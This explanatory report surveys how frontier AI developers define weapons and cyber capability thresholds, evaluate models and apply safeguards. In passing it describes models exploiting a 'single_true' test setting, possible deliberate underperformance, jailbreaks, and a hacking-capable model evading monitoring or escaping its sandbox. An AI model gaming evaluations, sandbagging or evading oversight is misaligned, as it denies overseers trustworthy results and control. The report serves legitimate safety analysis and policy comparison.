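# Safeguards against weapons and cyberattack misuse in frontier AI releases, and the capability thresholds in model cards

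## What do AI companies publish about weapons and hacking risks when they release a model?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test before release whether the models could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or break into computer systems. They publish a summary of the results in a document called a model card. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is the card for a fast, inexpensive model that Google released in August 2026. Most of the card covers product information such as prices, known faults, and benchmark scores in coding and office work. In a table on severe risks near the end, Google DeepMind writes that the model "did not reach any tracked or critical capability levels". Below the table, it adds that the model ships with updated safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for cyberattacks.

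The reliability of that statement's claim about levels depends on how the levels are defined and how hard testers tried to get the model to reach them. The same table partly explains why a model that falls short of every danger level might still need safeguards. Google DeepMind reports that the model crossed the alert threshold, an early warning line, for both CBRN and cyber.

### The basic terms

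Developers call their most capable general-purpose models frontier models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes a model card as a "simple, structured" overview of how a developer designed and evaluated a model. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards. For its leading models, Google DeepMind also publishes a longer report on severe risks, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). This report can come out later than the model. When Google DeepMind first posted the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, it promised the longer report "shortly", so outsiders initially had only a few sentences on each danger level.

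Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

The developer reports its results against a safety framework, its standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do if a model has them. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger these duties. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. The "tracked or critical" levels on the card are these TCLs and CCLs.

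Thresholds for misuse are mostly based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model may provide a good deal of uplift if it can work out why a procedure failed, because that used to require an experienced colleague. Reciting a chemistry textbook provides almost none, because the textbook is already available in libraries.

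A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse of a released model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate models that flag or block dangerous requests or answers), and ban accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Google DeepMind mentions jailbreaks under "Known Limitations" in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card and writes that it is still working to improve resistance to them.

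Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. A developer can therefore justify a release in two ways. It can argue that the model's inherent risk is low because the model is not capable enough to do serious damage, or it can concede the capability and argue that the safeguards keep the residual risk low enough. Google DeepMind made the first argument for Gemini 3.7 Flash and added safeguards as well. OpenAI could not make that argument for Astra, because it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, and OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

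### Why weapons and hacking

Nearly all safety frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists these and automated AI research as the three most common concerns. Frameworks also cover other dangers, such as AI that manipulates people.

One reason is the scale of the possible harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The more advanced of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns much greater harm, from weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

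The other reason is that a model might supply expertise that an attacker lacks. Anthropic calls scarce human expertise "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel chemical and biological weapons, and estimates that perhaps a few hundred people have it. If this scarcity has kept such attacks rare, a model with the same expertise removes the obstacle for everyone who can get the model to provide it.

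That argument depends on a premise that fits some weapons better than others. OpenAI points out that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialized equipment as well as knowledge, much of which is classified. It therefore designs its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and prioritizes biological tests. Cyberattacks mostly lack such physical obstacles, and OpenAI is also concerned about their volume, since a model that automates finding and exploiting flaws lets a small group do the work of a large one. Defenders can automate too, which Google DeepMind gives as one reason not to protect cyber-capable models even more tightly against theft. For CBRN, however, it stresses how hard it is to build defenses against certain threats.

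Both domains are also dual-use, meaning the same ability can serve harmless or harmful ends. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts its CBRN and cyber tests under the heading "dual-use capabilities". Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.7 Flash card lists among the model's selling points a score of 82.1% on LABBench2, a test of real-world biology research tasks, up from 76.1% for the previous model. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading laboratories, describes an earlier test in the same line, LAB-Bench, as a common way to gauge whether a model is becoming a biological risk in its *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A higher score on such a test suggests that a model is more useful to a cancer researcher but may also be more dangerous, and nobody has a way to produce only the benefit.

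Defenders also need to find security flaws in order to fix them, so a developer cannot have its model refuse everything about pathogens or software exploits. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is a drawback that developers track. On borderline prompts, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave unjustified refusals 0.84 percentage points more often than its predecessor. Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, describes the new safeguards as working against misuse "while enabling beneficial use cases".

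### From threat model to release

Each company follows much the same steps in order. The developer works out how someone could misuse a model and tests it for the abilities that misuse would require. It compares the results with its thresholds, then chooses safeguards and tests them. Then it decides whether to release the model, publishes its findings and monitors how people use the model.

Threat modelling means working out how a model could be misused. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers pick a broad domain, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and then use historical data and expert judgment to write scenarios of how an attack might unfold. These scenarios determine both the tests and the thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, defines each critical capability level (CCL) as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe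 harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. A path that nobody foresees, however, gets no threshold or test.

Google DeepMind runs a full capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It fully assesses an updated version only if the update is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. This rule matters because updates now come quickly. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash.

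OpenAI first runs quick tests on every model in scope. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, it also uses slower methods, such as having human experts try to obtain harmful help. It treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment. OpenAI describes a "holistic judgment" over all the evidence, and Google DeepMind acknowledges "some level of subjective analysis". Both companies err on the side of caution. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even with no direct evidence that they were. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical capability levels (CCLs), so that it has warning before a model reaches them. When a model crosses an alert threshold,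 the company must examine it more closely and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if Google DeepMind judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk, on the reasoning that it lacks the abilities needed for a serious attack. A model that reaches a misuse threshold needs safeguards and an assessment of the residual risk. If the threshold is a critical capability level (CCL), the model also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the release is acceptably safe.

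Companies test the safeguards by attacking them, using both automated tools and human testers, and then estimate how much risk is left. Google DeepMind considers the strength of the safeguards, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried this kind of misuse before, and what rival models already offer. It reasons that if an equally capable model with weaker protections is available elsewhere, its own release adds little risk. This seems right about marginal risk, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

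The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind assigns this decision to "the appropriate governance function" but does not specify its members in the framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers the risk acceptable and foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until further measures reduce it.

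Companies publish the model card at or around release and continue monitoring afterwards. OpenAI uses automated detection, human review and investigations to find misuse. Google DeepMind may revise a safety case in response to incidents.

In practice the steps overlap and repeat, and for the most capable models they now begin well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, first covers containing models during research, then use inside the company, and finally public release.

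### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea of a published safety framework in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dates its first version to September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed that December, according to its progress update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024.

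The same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine define capability thresholds, and only nine state conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

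AI companies began publishing this information voluntarily, but doing so is now partly a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets similar expectations for the companies that sign it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet these rules. The company still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law.

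All three early adopters have since rewritten their policies. OpenAI issued a second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework again.

Anthropic's safety policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026. Until the third major version, in February 2026, the policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such limits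 than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in under two years. The latest, of April 17, 2026, introduced the Tracked Capability Levels. These were four months old when the phrase "tracked or critical" appeared on the Gemini 3.7 Flash card. They did not yet exist when the company published its Gemini 3 Pro report in November 2025, so it could not have tested that model against them for the report.

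## Which capability thresholds do developers track, and how are they defined?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each define their own capability thresholds, so "no threshold reached" means something different on each company's model card. Most definitions pair an ability with a harm it could cause. The companies differ over which attackers the model would have to help, what those attackers could have done without it, and how severe the harm would have to be.

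### Chemical and biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that can help people who are not leading experts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High, the lower of the company's two levels, if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the term describes someone closer to a biology graduate than to a member of the public.

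Anthropic has a similar threshold for what it calls non-novel weapons. Like OpenAI's, it concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. But a model meets it only if it would significantly help them both make or obtain a weapon and use it, and if the weapon has "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped only with production would seem to meet OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

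Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources rather than their training. A model reaches the CBRN Critical Capability Level (CCL) if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in a set of reference scenarios, with additional expected harm "at severe scale". The CBRN Tracked Capability Level (TCL) uses the same actors and scenarios but requires only a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". On this wording, a trained scientist with very little money could count as a low-resourced actor.

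OpenAI and Anthropic also have a higher threshold for help that would matter to experts. OpenAI places a model at Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the top risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which spread easily and kill a large share of the people they infect. A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention, in which case there is no human uplift to measure.

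Anthropic's higher threshold covers a model that lets a well-resourced team do work, at any stage from designing a new weapon to spreading it, that would otherwise require recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programs. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for helping experts.

Only Google DeepMind has a threshold that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological help as a "research category", meaning that it studies the area but has not yet set High and Critical levels for it. If a model proved able to give such help, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

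### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber mainly concerns how many attacks people can carry out. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that now limit that number. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (decently protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks.

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI says that High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical could introduce unprecedented ones. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical.

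The High cyber threshold is also meant to guard against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI worries that a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring or break out of the sealed-off environments in which it runs. OpenAI could then lose track of the other risks as well. It therefore requires safeguards against such misbehavior before large-scale use inside the company. An outside critic notes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cyber is the only category that triggers these protections, and is "moderately worried" about the thresholds, especially this one. If the threshold is too high, safeguards against both hackers and the model itself will come too late.

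Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model reaches this level if it provides enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The definition does not specify the attacker, so help to a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could count.

Google DeepMind has no TCL for cyber, so a model that made many moderately damaging attacks easier, without adding severe harm, would not reach any capability level. The only threshold below the cyber CCL is its alert threshold, which Gemini 3.7 Flash crossed. Google DeepMind says it may add TCLs for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

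Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme dangers, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles other concerns elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out of the core threat models and thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them. This seems right to me, at least because the omission makes developers' thresholds harder to compare. OpenAI's highest designation so far is for cyber capability, which Anthropic's policy does not grade.

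### How much harm counts, and compared with what

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This is far above the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in its separate Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic compares the potential harm from novel weapons with that of COVID-19.

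Google DeepMind's definitions contain no numbers. An analyst at GovAI objects in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework does not explain how the two differ in practice.

The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous, because "severe" could describe either the expected harm or the size of the attack. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The additional expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. The model is probably well short of the CCL if "severe" describes the expected harm, but it may have reached the CCL if "severe" describes the size of the attack. The second reading fits better with the TCL,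 which refers to attacks that could cause significant harm.

Uplift is a comparison, so each company also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which is slightly harder to beat because those models could already give some help. Anthropic states no baseline for non-novel weapons.

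All of these baselines are fixed in the past, so developers can measure gains that accumulate across models. Suppose five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, from 1% to 11% in total. A company that compared each model only with the previous one might never find that a threshold had been crossed. Against a fixed baseline, the fifth model adds ten points. Google DeepMind considers rivals' current models only later, when it judges the residual risk.

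### What crossing a threshold triggers

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds because it does not run full assessments continuously, and a model could reach a CCL between two of them. Suppose a CCL corresponded to a score of 80 on some test, and models typically gained 10 points between assessments. A model that scored 75 today might pass 80 before the next assessment, so the alert threshold would have to be 70 or lower. The actual thresholds can also draw on expert judgment, and Google DeepMind may adjust them or test more often if progress speeds up. Unlike an alert threshold, which is a warning about a CCL, a TCL marks a level of danger in its own right.

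A CCL for misuse comes with a recommended level of security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), in addition to safeguards and a safety case. The weights need securing because anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards.

The recommendation for both the CBRN and cyber CCLs is "Security Level 2+". It builds on the second level of the research organization RAND's scale and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

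Google DeepMind does not set a higher security level for CBRN because it thinks the groups who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. This reasoning holds only if more capable thieves don't sell or leak the weights, which would put them in those groups' hands. For novel weapons, Anthropic thinks the whole industry would likely need security roughly at RAND's fourth level, but it does not commit to reaching that level on its own.

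Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release and strong security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve a package of safeguards it calls ASL-3, which includes classifiers, controls on who can get exemptions from them, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks.

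| Threshold | Whose uplift counts | Baseline | How much harm | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, CBRN TCL | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Significant but not severe | Safeguards and a residual risk assessment |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN CCL | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Severe, with no figure | The same, plus a safety case and Security Level 2+ |
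| Google DeepMind, cyber CCL | Any attacker | No generative AI | Severe, with no figure | Same as for the CBRN CCL |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release; strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or the model acting alone | Threats with no ready precedent | Same measure; could reach millions of deaths | Halt in development until adequate safeguards are specified |
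| OpenAI, High, cyber | Any attacker, through automation | Existing limits on the scale of attacks | Same measure as for biology | Safeguards before release and for large-scale internal use; strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | The model acting alone, or with only a general goal | Threats with no ready precedent | Same measure; potentially catastrophic | Halt in development until adequate safeguards are specified |
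| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | Catastrophic | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Safeguards at least as strong, covering more uses |

Meta and xAI define their thresholds differently. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 identifies catastrophic outcomes, then the scenarios that could produce them. It reserves its top level for a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario. This level is harder to reach than a threshold based on uplift, because a model that only made the attack much easier would be placed one level below. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 set a numerical limit, under which a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. This limit is easy to check,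 but it measures safeguards rather than capability, so a very dangerous model with good refusal training could meet it.

### How one model could get three different results

In a hypothetical case, a model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a known toxic agent that the graduate could not have made with the tools of 2021. Experts judge that an attack with the agent might kill several dozen people but could not plausibly kill thousands.

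Under the wording of OpenAI's definition, this model would be High because a novice could now create a known chemical threat. Someone at the company could object that the framework is meant for severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. OpenAI also uses its biological evaluations as indicators for the whole category, so the main tests might not show that a model much better at chemistry than at biology had crossed the threshold.

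Google DeepMind would probably conclude that the model had reached the CBRN TCL but not the CCL, if it counts several dozen deaths as significant rather than severe harm. The model would then need safeguards but not a safety case. Anthropic would probably conclude that the model had crossed none of its thresholds, because the harm doesn't meet its definition of catastrophic.

If the same model can also independently find and exploit flaws useful to an attacker in ordinary business software, it meets OpenAI's High threshold. It meets Google DeepMind's threshold only if the extra harm is severe, and Anthropic has no threshold for this capability.

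The order can also reverse. A model that could not help graduates but could do the work of a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team would cross Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold and probably OpenAI's Critical one. Whether it reached Google DeepMind's CCL would depend on whether a team with millions of dollars counts as "medium resourced".

### How the definitions have changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and ASLs only for groups of safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could release a model with ASL-2 safeguards if it was far enough below the thresholds, or with ASL-3 safeguards if it had passed one. ASL-3 mainly addressed chemical and biological threats from people with relatively modest resources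 and expertise.

According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a higher CBRN threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped assigning fixed lists of controls to future capabilities, which it had found too rigid, and instead described what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. It still uses the term ASL for safeguards already in place.

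Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", a change listed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The threshold now concerns any well-resourced team, rather than state programs as in 2025, and identifies the bottleneck that the model would have to remove.

Thezvi notes that Anthropic's thresholds have become more specific. The extra detail gives testers a clearer question, but it can also narrow the threshold. A model that replaced the specialist for half of the work might not meet it, because the definition requires the team to complete the whole job. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version, 3.4, as current on December 2.

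OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The April 2025 version kept only high and critical. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). It now allows the release of a model at the high level if the safeguards are good enough.

When OpenAI wrote that version, it believed that none of its models could pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. Sixteen months later, it was considering whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fit the systems it was building. OpenAI wants the revised framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release, so the current definitions may change.

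In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had sharpened its CCLs to identify the threats that call for the strictest measures. In April 2026, the company added the TCLs, which are lower thresholds, to catch "less extreme risks sooner". The same update raised the recommended security for misuse CCLs from RAND's level 2 to level 2+.

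### Why developers leave room for judgment

Google DeepMind argues that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk to balance safety with innovation. It also says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models more capable than today's.

Anthropic's case is more detailed because it tried stricter rules first. Its original policy required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold, measured by how much further the developer could scale up the model. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It also stopped fixing tests in advance. It said that such tests could miss new risks or trigger a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic has also had trouble wording its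 threshold for automated AI research precisely. It has revised the threshold twice since February 2026 and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic admits that this flexibility has a drawback, since one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A company can also interpret a loose definition in its own favor when a valuable model comes close to meeting it.

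The arguments for flexibility are stronger for tests and safeguards, which go out of date, than for the amount of harm. OpenAI put a number on severe harm without fixing its tests in advance, and Google DeepMind could also put numbers on "significant" and "severe" harm. The boundary between those two levels determines whether a model needs a safety case before release.

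## How do developers test whether a model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons?

Weapons thresholds concern what someone could do with a model's help. Developers can't test this directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes. The main ones, from least to most realistic, are exam-style question sets, longer tasks, expert red teaming of a whole attack scenario, and controlled trials that compare people with and without a model. The realistic tests are slow. A laboratory trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to METR (2026).

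Most published tests concern biology. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a "wet lab", where people handle cells and chemicals. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. For this reason, in many of the tests, a model must work out why an experiment failed.

### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten, so even a low percentage can be a good score. The 36 expert virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

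OpenAI uses the VCT as one of four tests for its High threshold. For each test it sets an "indicative threshold", usually the score that would place a model at the 80th percentile of human experts. The table compares results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Test | Contents | Human baseline | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
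|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions for Astra, 350 for GPT-5.6 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 written-answer questions on errors in published procedures | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
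| TroubleshootingBench | 156 written-answer questions on unpublished procedures | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column accounts for refusals, which would otherwise count as wrong answers. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's two scores are equivalent to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so it declined to fully answer about 16 questions. OpenAI counts all 16 as correct to get an upper bound. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold.

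Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests, as the GPT-5.6 models had, and OpenAI treats it as High capability as a precaution. But OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models, and may retire them. The human baselines also come from few people. A threshold set at the 80th percentile of twelve scientists is close to the third-best score, so recruiting one or two different people could have moved it noticeably.

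Astra fell short of the experts' threshold on well-known published procedures, where memorization should help most, and beat it on private ones. These results don't fit well with the common worry that models have memorized the answers to question sets from the internet.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI tests whether a model can help design something new. In four tests, the model predicts the results of real experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Three use unpublished data, so the model can't look up the answers. OpenAI also runs these three on a "helpful-only" version of the model that it has not trained to refuse.

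Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds. It came closest on a test of engineered viral shells, where it scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6, against a threshold of 0.600. On two of the other tests, its best scores were 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75. On the last, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40.

The basis for these thresholds is weak. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newer tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. None of the tests has a score from human experts for comparison, and nobody has shown what score would indicate that a model can design a dangerous pathogen.

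Two older design tests that OpenAI is retiring show how such tests can go wrong. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". The final Astra model scored 0.0%, far below the 20% expected from picking one candidate at random, which makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of biological skill. The other test graded designs against an older AI model's predictions, so a high score might only have meant that the new model had copied the older one's mistakes.

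Google DeepMind treats scores on multiple-choice tests as an indirect signal, because it considers the knowledge tested necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high one doesn't show that a model could help someone cause harm. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Google's previous best model on LAB-Bench, but not on the VCT. The company used less structured tests to interpret these results.

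### Longer tasks

One test uses open-ended questions, which Google DeepMind writes to cover different attackers, resources and intended harms. Reviewers judge whether the answers are accurate, add anything to what is on the web, and are detailed enough to act on. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but added little and lacked detail. The company concluded that the model would mainly save an attacker time. Open-ended questions get closer to what an attacker would want to know, but the result depends on reviewers' opinions, and Google DeepMind published no scores for this test.

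Other tasks have the model work as an agent with tools. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, a model reads scientific papers and tries to rebuild the specialized biological AI models they describe. The score is the share of the published performance that the rebuilt versions achieve. The helpful-only version of Astra scored 83%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69% on the same six tasks.

Two months earlier, however, OpenAI had reported 85% for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals. The set of tasks or the version of the model presumably differed. Comparing the headline figures in the two cards would therefore make Astra look slightly worse, although the direct comparison shows a clear gain.

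SecureBio also tests whether models can get around the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Astra scored 0.728, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726, but one of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. Expert reviewers then raised concerns about that answer's efficiency and reliability, and left open whether it would work in practice. An automated score can therefore overstate how useful an answer is, and similar averages can hide a new best result.

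Agentic tasks measure whether a model can complete work on a computer by itself. They don't measure whether a person with little training could guide the model to the same result, or do the physical work that would follow.

### Expert red teaming

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker. Google DeepMind has experts design detailed scenarios and divide each into stages. Each stage comes with a short summary of what someone could find using only the internet, and the experts try to get more than that from the model. Gemini 3 Pro offered "minimal uplift" over this baseline in all four CBRN domains.

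Outside testers ran their own scenarios for chemical and biological risks. They found that the model could save time for technically trained users but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training. A novice who can't recognize a wrong answer may be better off without it. Expert red teaming is therefore a weak test of how much a novice would benefit, because experts know what to ask and can discard the mistakes. The written baseline is also limited, because a summary of what is on the web doesn't show what a determined person would find and understand in a month of searching.

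Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the CBRN alert threshold that Gemini 3.7 Flash later crossed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the newer model separately against the CBRN Critical and Tracked Capability Levels. It covers question sets in a section on additional evaluations and considers whether the model recognized the tests or deliberately underperformed.

Red teaming matters most where the threshold concerns rare expertise, because few people can write questions that would challenge a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's recent decisions involve such a threshold. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons but did not cross the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought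 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Significant help alone does not meet the threshold for novel weapons, which requires the model to substitute for the scarce specialist.

In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". Its case relied heavily on experts who found gaps in the model's strategic judgment and technical advice. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. A panel that small can spot a serious mistake, but if it finds the model's advice unimpressive, three other experts might disagree.

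SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol manually and concluded that it could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. This result also suggests that the most important gains may not go to novices. The model still had important weaknesses in judgment, communication and decisions about risk.

### Controlled trials

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers assign some participants to use AI models and others to use only the internet, give both groups the same work, and compare the results. Anthropic included such a trial on acquiring biological weapons in its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, and the uplift it found contributed to the decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards. Earlier trials often had only eight to ten participants, so chance could easily produce or hide an effect.

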